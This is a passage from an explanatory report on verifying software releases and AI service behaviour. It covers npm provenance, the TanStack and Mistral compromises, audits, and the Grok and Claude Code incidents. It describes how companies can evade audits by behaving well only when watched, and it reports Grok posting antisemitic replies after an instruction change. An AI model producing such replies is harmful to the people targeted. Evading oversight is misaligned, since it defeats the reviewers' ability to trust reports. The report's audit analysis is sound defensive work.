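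GitHub's announcement includes the provenance statement for version 1.2.0 of a package called sigstore. The statement contains the package's full hash, a commit beginning 5b8c0801, a workflow called release.yml and the number of the build run. An investigator can use it to trace the installed package to the exact source code. The run number also leads to the build log, but only until GitHub deletes that log. The entry in the transparency log is permanent, so a company that publishes provenance still has some evidence of how it built a release after the build logs are deleted.

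### What a user can check

A programmer can verify every package in a project with one command, `npm audit signatures`. It runs the first five checks below, but users have to do the last one themselves.

| Check | What a failure probably means |
|---|---|
| The hash in the statement matches the downloaded file | This isn't the file the build produced. The download may be damaged, or someone may have altered the copy. |
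| The signature matches the statement | Someone changed the statement after the build signed it, or the record is damaged. |
| The certificate comes from Sigstore | Someone else issued it, or the user's copy of npm is out of date. |
| Rekor received the statement while the certificate was valid | Someone may have signed it later, with a key that should no longer have existed. |
| npm's publish attestation is valid | There is no proof that npm accepted this version from an authorised publisher. |
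| The repository and workflow are the expected ones | The package comes from another project, or from an unusual release process. |

People often skip the last check, whether the attestation names the repository they expected, although the other five are of little use without it. An impostor can build a malicious package in their own repository and get valid provenance for it. The attestation will correctly name the impostor's repository, so only a user who knows which repository to expect will notice the substitution.

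An old copy of npm can make the check fail, so a failure doesn't prove an attack. The sensible response is to save the file and the error message, update npm and run the check again before installing anything.

The `npm audit signatures` command reports an error when a check fails, but not when an attestation is missing. In the sample output in npm's documentation, a project has 1,267 packages, all with valid registry signatures, but only 74 with attestations. The other 1,193 produce no warning. These figures are an illustration, not an estimate of the share of packages that carry provenance, but any team can run the command to get the count for its own software.

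Packages can lack provenance for innocent reasons. npm doesn't generate it for builds on CircleCI, a build service it otherwise supports, or for builds from private repositories. Some developers turn it off, and others publish from their own computers. Missing provenance is more suspicious when earlier versions of the same package had it.

### The SLSA build levels

Two valid attestations can differ greatly in how hard they would be to forge. SLSA grades the build that produced each one, and SLSA's *Build* lists the current levels.

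| Level | Requirement | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Build L0 | None | Nothing |
| Build L1 | Provenance exists, but may be unsigned or incomplete | Honest mistakes, such as building from the wrong commit |
| Build L2 | A hosted build service generates and signs the provenance | Tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The service also isolates builds from each other and keeps signing secrets away from the build's own steps | Tampering during the build |

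Provenance at L1 is easy to forge. At L2, forging it takes a deliberate attack, though possibly an easy one, and SLSA says this should deter people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. At L3, the attacker would have to exploit a flaw in the build service, which SLSA describes as beyond most attackers.

L2 and L3 differ mainly in whom the user has to trust. At L2, the user has to trust every developer who can influence the build steps, because any of them could compromise the build. At L3, the user trusts the build service instead. SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026) notes, however, that developers on GitHub currently reach L3 by using a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow.

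npm's built-in provenance reaches L2. A company that writes "our packages carry provenance" in an incident report should therefore also give the level, because readers may assume a protection that the build didn't have.

### Origin and content

Provenance shows where a file came from, but not that the file is safe or that it contains what the developer meant to publish.

Larkfield's faulty version 3.4.0 would have passed every check in the user's table. The build service would have followed the altered packaging settings, packed the access key into the archive, computed the archive's hash and signed it. A release that includes a source map by mistake, as Claude Code's did, also passes, because the build put the file there and the hash covers it.

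An attestation would still have helped someone checking Larkfield's claim that an engineer had deleted a line from those settings by mistake. It would have ruled out the rival explanation that someone swapped the archive after the build, and it would have led the checker to the commit with the missing line. But an intruder using the engineer's account could have made the same commit, so the claim's grade would still be "consistent".

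### The TanStack compromise

On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages from TanStack, a collection of free software for building user interfaces. All of them appeared between about 19:20 and 19:26 UTC, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026). These versions stole passwords and keys from the computers that installed them. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026) summarises the postmortem TanStack later published.

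All 84 carried valid provenance. The attestations named TanStack's real repository and release workflow, and GitHub's build service. Even a user who made all six checks, including the one the command leaves out, would have found nothing wrong.

The checks passed because the attackers had got their own code running inside TanStack's genuine release build. They didn't have to forge the attestations, which accurately recorded which build had produced the packages.

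Several news reports said that the packages had valid L3 attestations, which would have meant that the highest level of the standard had failed. SLSA disputes this because npm's provenance is L2, and argues that an L3 build service would have blocked the route the attackers took. SLSA has an obvious interest in defending its own standard, but readers can check its argument against the published requirements. L3 requires that one build must not influence another and that builds must not have access to signing secrets, and either protection would have stopped the attack.

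The attackers first got in through an unsafe setting in one of TanStack's workflows. L3 wouldn't have fixed this, because SLSA's build levels don't cover such settings. The same mistake could have let the attackers steal credentials for use elsewhere.

The attack also contradicts npm's documentation. TanStack's release workflow used trusted publishing, in which a registry accepts packages from a named workflow that proves its identity with a short-lived token. The developer no longer has to store a password-like token that a thief could use for months. npm says the short-lived tokens "cannot be extracted or reused", but according to SLSA, the attackers extracted one and published with it. Trusted publishing is still much safer than a stored token, but a company shouldn't repeat npm's claim in an incident report.

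Both build runs that published the malicious releases failed, which was one public clue that distinguished them from ordinary releases. The runs failed because TanStack's own tests caught a problem after the packages were already out. The usual tools for checking provenance don't check whether the build succeeded. SLSA estimates that an alarm for packages published during failed builds would have gone off within minutes. OSV's record of the advisory dates from 00:12 UTC, nearly five hours after the last malicious package appeared.

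### Grading Mistral's advisory

The malicious TanStack packages contained a self-spreading program, called a worm, that reached more than 170 packages from other developers. Those packages included the French AI company Mistral's software kits, which programmers use to connect their products to its models.

Mistral (2026) published an advisory on 12 May and closed its investigation on 14 May. The advisory lists nine affected versions on npm and one, 2.4.6, on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. It gives the times of exposure, commands for finding the bad versions, and instructions to replace any password or key the malware could have reached. It is a good warning to users, but it gives little detail about what happened at Mistral, and some of its claims are hard to assess.

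| Mistral's claim | Grade | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| PyPI version 2.4.6 steals credentials | Confirmed | A saved copy that matches PyPI's hash |
| The malicious code in the npm versions can't run | Consistent | Saved copies of the nine archives |
| The npm and PyPI versions were each available for about three hours | Consistent | The registries' times of upload and removal |
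| "An affected developer device was involved" | Consistent | An examination of the device, and the registries' login records |
| There was "no impact on Mistral global infrastructure" | Depends on the definition | A list of the systems Mistral examined, with access records |
| The investigation is closed | Not testable | The findings |

OSV's *MAL-2026-3608* (2026), which draws on Google's open-source security team, is the best outside support for Mistral's account of the malicious PyPI version. It also reports that the package steals credentials, but adds that the malware tries to spread to every package it can access and to remain on the computer. This may describe the worm in general rather than version 2.4.6. If it does apply to 2.4.6, users who publish their own software should also check their recent releases, a step that Mistral's list of remedies doesn't mention.

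According to Mistral, the malicious code in the npm versions fails because it calls a file that isn't in the package. Anyone with a saved copy could quickly confirm this by looking for the file. GitLab's *GHSA-jgg6-4rpr-wfh7* (2026) describes the packages as containing a "broken dropper", a program that should have installed the malware but couldn't. GitLab's entry lists Mistral's security notice as a source, so it adds little independent confirmation. It does give exact times for the npm packages, from 22:45 UTC on 11 May to 01:53 the next morning, or 3 hours and 8 minutes.

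Missing provenance can help show how an attacker published a release. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that Mistral's public repository had no tag, commit or build run for version 2.4.6, and that the upload bypassed the company's normal release process, which uses trusted publishing. So the attacker didn't take over Mistral's build, as happened at TanStack, and must have had another way to upload to PyPI. A credential stolen from either a developer's computer or a server would explain that well.

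Anyone could have checked the repository in May. By December, GitHub had probably deleted the history of build runs under the shorter retention limit it introduced in October. An outsider can still look for the tag and the commit, but their absence is weaker evidence now because someone could have deleted them since.

A user who required provenance from the expected workflow would have accepted the malicious TanStack packages but rejected Mistral's PyPI version. Checking provenance is worthwhile even though it failed in the more famous of the two attacks, because attackers so often use stolen credentials to publish malware.

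They also show why adopting trusted publishing isn't enough if the older methods still work. On npm, a package with a trusted workflow still accepts ordinary tokens and manual uploads until the owner turns them off. npm recommends turning them off once the new method works. A company that reports "we have moved to trusted publishing" as a corrective action should say whether it has done this.

Mistral described the effect on its own systems differently in three statements. In its advisory, it reported "no impact" on its "global infrastructure". In the notice that GitLab reproduces, it said more carefully that there was "no indication that Mistral infrastructure was compromised". But in a press statement quoted in TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*, it confirmed that the attackers had compromised a codebase management system, and said its hosted services, user data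 and research environments were unaffected.

Most engineers would consider a system for managing source code to be infrastructure. The statements are compatible only if "global infrastructure" means something narrower, such as the servers that run Mistral's models for customers. The advisory doesn't define the term. It also doesn't mention the codebase system, so a customer who read only the advisory would have missed the most serious part of the incident.

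The attackers, a group called TeamPCP, claimed to have taken about 450 repositories and offered to sell them for up to $25,000. Mistral didn't confirm what the group had. If its press statement was right, the advisory could have said: "The attacker reached our system for managing source code. We are checking which repositories they copied. We have found no access to customer data or to the servers that run our models."

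On 17 September, four months after an earlier incident, someone advertised Mistral's source code on a criminal forum. *Mistral AI dément un piratage de son code source* (Baba Aissa, 2026) reports that the company denied any intrusion into its systems. The code on sale looked a lot like the code from May, according to *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026). If it was the same code, the denial of a new breach was probably correct, but that would also confirm that attackers had copied source code in May. Mistral could test this by comparing hashes of the files on sale with hashes of its own files from before and after the first incident. Any file written after May would show that the seller had a newer source.

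### Reproducible builds

Provenance is reliable only if the people running the build service are honest and the service hasn't been compromised. A reproducible build requires much less trust in the service, because other people can repeat the build on their own computers and check whether they get an identical file.

The comparison uses hashes, which change with even a tiny edit to a file. With SHA-256, a common method, a file containing only "hello world" has a hash beginning b94d27b9. Adding a line break at the end gives a hash beginning a948904f. Comparing the hashes shows that the files differ, but not by how much.

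Suppose two outsiders, Ana and Ben, rebuild Larkfield's version 3.5.0 from the public source. Each value below is the first eight characters of an invented hash.

| Archive | Hash |
|---|---|
| Published by Larkfield | 91c4e07a |
| Ana's first attempt | 5d20b8f3 |
| Ana's second attempt, with the build date set to the commit's date | 91c4e07a |
| Ben's attempt, with the same date setting | 91c4e07a |

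Ana's first attempt failed because the build writes the current date into the program, and Ana ran it a week after Larkfield did. Differences like this are common and harmless. Builds can also differ because they used different versions of a build tool or packed the files in a different order. To narrow down the cause, Ana can unpack both archives and compare file hashes to see which few files differ.

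Once the hashes match, Ana and Ben know that Larkfield's archive is what the public source code produces, without having to trust Larkfield's build service or read its logs. They still have to trust the build tools, so it helps if Ben installs them independently of Ana.

Suppose that Ana and Ben both get 91c4e07a but Larkfield's published archive has the hash e6f1270c. The difference could be harmless, for instance if Larkfield used an undocumented setting. But since two strangers got the same result, Larkfield needs to explain why its archive differs. SLSA points out that this check would have revealed the TanStack attack, because a clean rebuild wouldn't have matched the poisoned packages.

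Cline's postmortem would have been stronger with a rebuild of its past releases. In an earlier case, an attacker pressured the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, into handing over access. *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists the handover as the root cause and non-reproducible release files as a contributing factor. If people had routinely rebuilt the releases, they might have noticed that the published files didn't match the source.

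A matching rebuild doesn't show that the source code is safe. If the source contains a malicious commit, everyone who builds it gets the same malicious file. Rebuilding also reproduces honest mistakes, so Ana and Ben would both have got an exact copy of Larkfield's version 3.4.0, including the access key. And a rebuild needs the source, which many AI developers keep private.

Some organisations routinely rebuild packages and offer them from their own repositories. A user who installs from one of these repositories avoids a compromise of the original build service, even if the rebuilt file isn't identical to the original, but has to trust the rebuilder.

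Companies can also use a rebuild to fill a gap in their records. SLSA allows a hosted service to generate the provenance during a later reproducible build instead of the original one. A company that published a release without provenance and then had an incident could have a build service repeat the build from the same commit. If the hashes match, the new provenance is good evidence for the old release. Whether this works depends on how the company set up its build. The company can only find out by trying, and it is much better to do that on an ordinary release than during an incident.

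### Approval before release

Signatures and rebuilds help people detect a bad package after publication. Staged publishing on npm can stop one beforehand by holding a release in a queue until a person approves it. GitHub made the feature generally available on 22 May 2026, eleven days after the TanStack attack.

A workflow can use its identity token to add a package to npm's approval queue, but only a person can approve the package. Companies can also limit a workflow to adding packages to this queue, and npm then refuses any attempt by the workflow to publish directly. With this setting, an attacker who controls the build can produce a malicious package with valid provenance but can't release it without a person's approval.

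| Failure | Would approval catch it? |
|---|---|
| An attacker takes over the build, as at TanStack | Probably, if the workflow can only add to the queue, because nobody was expecting a release |
| An attacker publishes with a stolen token, as at Cline | Yes, if the company has also turned off publishing by token |
| An attacker controls a maintainer's computer | Perhaps, if the second factor is on another device |
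| The archive contains an extra file by mistake | Only if the maintainer looks inside |
| Someone has added malicious code to the source | Unlikely, because the release looks normal |

Staged publishing is best at catching releases that nobody planned. A TanStack maintainer who found 84 new versions in the queue on a Monday evening would hardly have needed to open one to know something was wrong. Staged publishing is much weaker against mistakes in a planned release, such as the inclusion of a source map or Larkfield's access key. The maintainer is expecting the package and sees the right name and version, so they can easily approve it in a few seconds without checking its contents.

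npm does provide what a careful reviewer needs. The maintainer can download the archive from the queue and inspect it, and the approval page lists each package's hash. But npm doesn't require anyone to look, and batch approval makes it easy not to. A batch can include only one version of each package, yet a tired maintainer could still have approved all 84 TanStack versions in a few batches.

A company that presents staged publishing as a corrective action should therefore say what the reviewer has to do. If it says only that "a maintainer now approves every release," the maintainer could be approving releases without examining them. It could instead say that a maintainer compares the list of files with the previous version's and records any difference before approving. That check would have caught Larkfield's key, and an investigator could later ask for the records. The company could also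 have a separate build service rebuild the package while it waits in the queue, and the maintainer would approve it only if the two hashes matched.

The company should also give the date the setting took effect. On npm, workflows authorised since 3 September 2026 use the queue by default, and the owner has to choose to allow direct publishing. npm didn't change how older workflows behave, so many established packages have no approval step unless somebody has added one.

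## Verifying a release process that is closed to the public

Much commercial AI software comes from private repositories, and npm offers no provenance for packages built from them, even if anyone can download the packages. GitHub mentioned this limit in July 2025, when it made trusted publishing generally available. npm's documentation, which covers changes up to September 2026, still lists it as a known limitation.

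A company with private source code can still use trusted publishing, which makes its credentials safer, but its users get no signed statement of where a package came from. Such a statement would help them only a little, because it would refer to a commit they couldn't open. Someone with access to the company's internal systems has to check whether it followed its own release process.

### Reviewing a private pipeline

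Suppose Larkfield makes its repository private and hires an outside reviewer. They first have to agree on a claim that the reviewer can test, such as "Since 1 July, a maintainer has compared the file list of every npm release with the previous version's before approving it." This claim covers a definite set of releases and an action that should leave a record, whereas "Our releases are secure" is too vague. The reviewer should also write down in advance what will count as a failure, as Brundage and colleagues recommend for AI audits generally. Otherwise Larkfield or the reviewer can excuse a missing approval as a "documentation gap" after seeing the results.

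Next, the reviewer obtains the pipeline definition, which is the workflow file, the packaging settings and any scripts they call, along with their history. When one workflow calls another, npm checks the name of the calling workflow, not the name of the workflow that contains the publish command, so the reviewer has to read both.

The reviewer also needs a list of everyone and everything that can publish, which may be longer than Larkfield expects. According to npm, one package can have up to ten trusted publishers, and people with ordinary tokens may be able to publish too. Permission to move distribution tags, which determine the version people get by default, is separate, so a workflow that can't publish could still send users back to an old, faulty version. The reviewer should look at the live settings with a Larkfield employee. Cline's team relied on a settings page that didn't list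 the exposed token, so the reviewer should also try any credential that Larkfield says it has cancelled.

The reviewer then traces a sample of releases from approval to upload. The list of releases should come from npm, because Larkfield might leave one out of its own list. For each release in the sample, the reviewer follows the archive's hash back to the build log, the commit and the approval, and checks that the times are in the right order. An approval dated four minutes after the upload is a failure. The reviewer can also compare totals. If npm lists 80 versions and Larkfield has 79 approvals, one release was published outside the release process, as the malicious version of Mistral's Python package was.

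After that, the reviewer repeats a few builds under a confidentiality agreement, using independently installed build tools. Brundage and colleagues describe ways to protect the source code during this work, such as giving auditors monitored company devices or having them work on the premises. If the hashes match, the reviewer can tell the public that a particular archive came from source code the reviewer has seen. The reviewer can also publish the hash of that source so a later investigator can tell whether Larkfield is presenting the same code.

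Records show that a check took place, but not that it works. To test the check, the reviewer plants a forbidden file, such as a dummy access key or a source map, and sends the build through the normal process, stopping just before publication. One senior person at Larkfield has to know about the test, but the people who approve releases shouldn't, because they would look harder than usual. It is worth planting several kinds of file, because a check that blocks only file names ending in ".map" would have stopped the Claude Code leak but not Larkfield's access key.

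Finally, the reviewer publishes the scope and the result. Larkfield can correct factual errors in the draft, but its comments should stay on record. Brundage and colleagues want audit reports to list anything the auditor didn't examine and why, and they advise auditors to draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Larkfield's reviewer might write:

> Larkfield published 80 versions on npm between 1 July and 31 October. We chose 60 at random, and each had a file-list comparison dated before its upload. We rebuilt five and got identical archives. We planted three forbidden files, and the checks stopped two. Larkfield has since fixed the checks to stop the third. We did not examine the editor extension or the hosted service. Larkfield paid for this review.

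The sentence about the editor extension matters because a review can be accurate about one product and still mislead readers about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this "portfolio blindness".

### Testing a promised fix

A reviewer can use the same steps to test a corrective action. After releasing the faulty version 3.4.0, Larkfield promised an automatic check of the file list by 30 June and said that a build containing a dummy key must fail. The reviewer should run that build twice, once through the pipeline as it was in May and once through the current one. The old pipeline should let the key through. If it doesn't, the test is probably checking something other than the fix.

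The settings history shows when the check took effect, and a sample of later releases shows whether it ran each time. The reviewer also has to find out who can skip the check. Many companies have a faster route for urgent repairs, and a check that doesn't cover this route won't run when people are most rushed.

Anthropic could have commissioned such a test after the Claude Code leak. Boris Cherny said that the team had improved its release automation, but outsiders can't confirm this. A reviewer could list every route by which Claude Code reaches npm, including any manual one, and try to publish a source map through each. The reviewer could then publish the result without revealing any code.

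A finding like this goes out of date when someone edits the pipeline. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors should state the conditions their conclusions depend on, and that the conclusions should lapse when those conditions change. For Larkfield, the conditions could be the workflow file and the list of publishers. The reviewer would publish a hash of each, and Larkfield would announce any change.

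### How much a clean sample proves

Suppose a fraction *p* of Larkfield's releases skipped the comparison. If the reviewer picks *n* releases at random, the chance that none of them is a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

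| Releases sampled, all clean | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Rough value, 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Even if all 60 releases were clean, the process's failure rate could still be about one in twenty.

The formula assumes the sample is a small part of a long series. Larkfield published only 80 versions in the period, and the reviewer saw three-quarters of them, so the result is stronger. If two of the 80 had skipped the comparison, the reviewer would have had about a 6% chance of missing both. If three had, the chance of missing all three would have been 1.4%. The reviewer can say with 95% confidence that at most two versions skipped the comparison in those four months. The 5% bound still applies to predictions about future releases.

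If the reviewer finds one failure in a sample of 60, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 7.7%. The reason for the failure is then more important than the rate, because the same problem might affect many other releases, such as every release made on a Friday.

Random sampling is poor at finding a single bad release. In the week after its leak, Claude Code came out once each weekday, which would be roughly 250 versions a year. A random sample of 60 would have only a 24% chance of including any particular one, such as the version with the source map. A reviewer can improve the odds by adding the releases most likely to have gone wrong, such as those made by hand, late at night or after a failed build. These don't count towards the 3/*n* calculation because the reviewer didn't choose them at random. Some checks are quick enough to run on every release. For example, a short program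 can compare the file lists of all 250 versions.

The calculation assumes that the reviewer recognises every failure in the sample. If the reviewer would notice only four out of five failures, the bound for 60 clean releases rises from 4.9% to 6.1%. A forged approval is a worse problem because it looks the same as a real one, so examining more releases doesn't help.

### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues designed their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) partly to show readers which of these weaknesses remain. The levels are for audits of whole frontier AI companies, on topics from dangerous capabilities to data security, but the logic also works for a release process.

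| Level | Work | Rough cost | What the auditor could find | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks or a few months on one system, relying heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 | Glaring gaps between stated policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months, with sampled logs, decision records and staff interviews | $1 million or more | Negligence; favourable results the company had cherry-picked | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
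| AAL-3, high | Several years, with full access and continuous monitoring | Several million dollars a year | Most concealment and corner-cutting | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous, with several independent teams, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Evasion methods that nobody has thought of |

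Anthropic stated that nobody had bypassed the normal safeguards before the Claude Code leak. To test this claim, an AAL-1 auditor could read the written release procedure and report whether it required a check. An AAL-2 auditor would compare the procedure with the log from 30 March and interview the people involved, which would probably settle the matter if Anthropic is honest. An AAL-3 auditor would already have been monitoring releases when the leak happened. Only an AAL-4 auditor could conclude that Anthropic was very unlikely to have altered the log.

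Larkfield's review is closest to AAL-2 because its conclusions come from direct evidence, though it is much narrower. One of Brundage and colleagues' sample conclusions for AAL-2 is that the auditor "confirmed the release gate was followed for this deployment". They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they counted the evaluator METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks among the first AAL-1 audits, so there was little experience even at the lowest level.

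### Cost, secrecy and dependence on the client

For a developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the top estimate for an AAL-1 audit is 0.12% of that. The same audit could ruin a small company like Larkfield, but a small company doesn't need an audit of everything it does. Planting three files and tracing 60 releases would probably take an experienced engineer a few weeks, and Larkfield could automate much of the work for next time.

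The need for secrecy is a more serious objection, since anyone who sees the source code or a list of security weaknesses could leak it. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and the security testers they pay to attack their systems. In a merger, for example, a "clean team" can study the other company's secrets but takes no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Technical protections are less mature. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tested software that lets both sides keep their material private during an evaluation, but only on small systems that weren't in real use.

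A reviewer can also use file lists, approvals and logs to check every step of a release process except the rebuild, which requires the source code. Publishing the report carries a risk, because an attacker who reads that "the third file got through" learns what to try. Larkfield's reviewer should withhold that finding until the company has repaired the weakness, and then publish it.

The hardest objection to answer is that the company usually chooses and pays the reviewer. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard, whose auditors failed to stop huge frauds, as warnings about auditors who depend on a few large clients. Making the fee independent of the result isn't enough, because the reviewer may still want next year's contract. Auditors also depend on AI companies for access. Other professions reduce the conflict of interest by capping the share of an auditor's revenue from one client,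 typically at 10% or 15%, and by making people wait before they move between auditor and client.

Payment by insurers, a regulator's fund or an industry levy would be better in principle. Brundage and colleagues say there is little evidence on how well these work and don't recommend a particular one, though they wanted progress by the end of 2026. In the meantime, a company can reduce the reviewer's discretion by fixing the list of releases first and then drawing the sample with a public random number, such as the next day's lottery result. Neither side can then choose to leave out an awkward release. This makes a favourable result harder to arrange, although it doesn't make the reviewer independent.

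### Grok's published prompts

There is no public registry of releases for a hosted model, so a reviewer has to rely on other sources. Two incidents at xAI show how much outsiders then have to take on trust, even when the company publishes part of the system.

VentureBeat printed xAI's full statement on Grok's May 2025 replies about South Africa. In it, xAI said the unauthorised change to the prompt was made at about 3:15 a.m. PST on 14 May. California was on daylight time, so this could mean 10:15 or 11:15 UTC. Besides publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, the company promised to prevent employees from changing them without review and to set up a 24-hour team to monitor Grok's answers. It didn't quote the change or say who had made it. A reply Grok generated blaming "some rogue employee" isn't evidence of who did, because a chatbot can produce such a sentence from other people's posts.

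In July, Grok posted antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler. This time xAI gave a much fuller explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code around Grok started feeding it old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. The update was live for 16 hours. By experimentally removing instructions, xAI identified three lines as responsible, including one that described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Sixteen hours after 11 p.m. is 3 p.m. the next day, or 6 p.m. in New York, which fits Engadget's report that xAI paused the replies that evening.

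The explanation also showed that the published prompts were incomplete. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this line wasn't anywhere in their history. In May, xAI had told the public that it could review "every prompt change that we make to Grok", but two months later outsiders couldn't have seen the most important change.

Willison blamed xAI's manual process for updating the published copy. xAI's account suggests another reason. If code inserted the old instructions while Grok was running, a repository of current prompts wouldn't have contained them, however often xAI updated it. In either case, the published prompts weren't the complete text that reached the model.

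The fix that xAI promised in May may also have been too narrow. It was supposed to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, but xAI blamed the July failure on a change to other code, which the review could have missed even if it worked as promised. On 21 July, fourteen US senators and two members of the House asked xAI which checks it had put in place since May (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). They asked for an answer by 11 August, but xAI doesn't appear to have published one.

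The prompt may not have been the whole cause. Willison relayed the programmer Ian Bicking's objection that a small prompt change can't push other companies' models into such behaviour. Bicking was responding to earlier suspicions about a different prompt change, but his objection applies equally to the three lines. If Grok behaved normally without them, they were a root cause, but weak safety training could have been another. Outsiders can partly test this by giving the same lines to other models. If those models remain polite, the lines alone probably don't explain what happened.

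### Checking which prompt is in use

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) compared eight developers in November 2025 and found that only Anthropic and xAI published their prompts. Anthropic's covered the Claude website and mobile apps but not the API, through which other companies' software uses the model, and left out the descriptions of Claude's tools. According to the comparison, xAI released its prompts regularly. In April 2026, however, Willison called Anthropic the only major lab to publish the prompts for its chat systems. Either xAI had stopped by then or Willison wasn't counting it, so anyone relying on xAI's repository should first check the date of the latest change.

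Outsiders can check a published prompt by asking the model to print the one it is using, but this is not always reliable. In July 2025, a user of Grok 4 Heavy, the most expensive version, asked for its prompt and got a refusal. Willison at first took this as a deliberate block, then added that it might be a display fault, or that the model might have been searching the web and finding the prompt for ordinary Grok 4. A model that can search could also copy the published prompt from GitHub, so a match would not prove that the model is using it.

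Outsiders can learn more from a specific change. In mid-July 2025, xAI published a new instruction that Grok's answers must not come from "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". Willison (2025) linked to the commit, so anyone could read the wording and test whether Grok still looked up Musk's opinions. If Grok stopped doing so, that would be consistent with xAI using the new prompt, though a filter could have the same effect.

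Tests of a model's output are generally weak because the company controls everything except the question. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors usually see only a fixed interface, and that methods based on output alone often fail against realistic ways of swapping one model for another.

A reviewer with access to xAI's servers could do much better. *AISPA* (2026) argues for third-party audits of system prompts that stay confidential, since publishing a prompt can help attackers. The same approach would work for a prompt that is already public. To test whether the published text is the complete set of standing instructions sent to the model, the reviewer would capture the instructions at random times and compare their hash with the published version's. The capture has to happen after all the surrounding code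 has run, because a reviewer who only opened the prompt file on 8 July would have found nothing wrong.

A company that knows when it is being reviewed could still behave well only at those times. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes an audit that avoids this problem for the model itself. The company publishes a hash that commits it to one model without revealing the model, and its servers record the scores used to choose each word. An auditor sends ordinary-looking questions and asks for proof that the answers came from the committed model only after receiving them, when it is too late for the company to substitute a better model. The hash covers only the model, so the prompt would need a similar commitment.

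### Anthropic's April 2026 quality report

Users can notice a change in a hosted service before the company does, as happened with Claude Code in spring 2026. Anthropic later gave dates for the three changes that led to users' complaints.

| Change | In effect | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default setting for reasoning | 4 March to 7 April | 34 days |
| Bug that kept discarding earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | 15 days |
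| Prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | 4 days |

According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), users described very different symptoms depending on when they used the program and for what. One bug, for example, affected only sessions left idle for more than an hour. The combined effect looked like a vague, general decline, and Anthropic at first had trouble distinguishing these complaints from the usual ones. Its own tests didn't reproduce the problems.

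The dates also show why a sceptic's test might not have established whether the complaints were justified. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported the complaints on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained them. By 14 April, Anthropic had repaired two of the faults and hadn't yet introduced the third. Someone who tried Claude Code that day might reasonably have concluded that the users were imagining things, but would have encountered a new fault three days later.

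Even Anthropic had trouble detecting the harm from the prompt instruction, which limited Claude to 25 words between actions and, for most tasks, 100 words in a final answer. Several weeks of testing showed no harm, and Anthropic found a 3% drop on one test only after it used a broader set. If a model passes 70% of its tasks, reliably detecting a fall to 67% takes more than 3,000 runs of each version, so no individual user could have proved the drop from a few sessions with poor results.

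Users could provide examples. Anthropic thanked those who had sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible cases, and said they had made the repairs possible. A useful complaint therefore includes the exact request and reply, the time, the program's version and the reasoning setting. People who kept such records could later compare them with Anthropic's dates. They could also test its statement that the API wasn't affected, but only if they had been saving the API's answers since February.

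Anthropic removed the prompt instruction by releasing a new version of Claude Code, which suggests that the text was in the program that users install. If so, anyone with a copy from 16 to 20 April can search it for the instruction. Users have no such copies of the code that supplied Grok's old instructions.

Anthropic promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to add a trial period and a gradual release for "any change that could trade off against intelligence". A reviewer could check the first promise in the same way as Larkfield's file check, taking the sample from the list of prompt changes since April. The reviewer could also plant the old instruction to write less as a fault, since Anthropic already knows that it does harm. If the tests don't catch it now, they aren't broad enough. The second promise has a gap, because someone has to decide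 which changes could affect intelligence. After weeks of tests that found no problem, the instruction to write less might not have qualified.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation could give users some of this evidence without a reviewer. The company runs its service in a protected part of the processor, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which even the server's own operating system can't read or modify. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) and *πCreds* (2026) describe how a user can then check what is running there:

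1. The user's software sends the server a new random number.
2. The hardware computes a measurement, which is a hash of the code loaded in the enclave.
3. It signs the measurement and the random number with a key that the manufacturer built into the chip. The number prevents the server from replaying an old answer.
4. The user's software checks the signature, compares the measurement with the one it expects, and sends its data only if they match.

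Apple uses this method for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too large for its phones. Apple publishes every production build for inspection, and the user's device decides whether to accept a server, according to *A CA Built for the Threat Model We Actually Have* on the blog Unmitigated Risk. The method also works with large models. *πCreds* reports that recent graphics processors support it, many companies already offer it, and many workloads slow down very little. Anthropic has described a similar system, Confidential Inference, for keeping customers' data encrypted except while the model is processing it.

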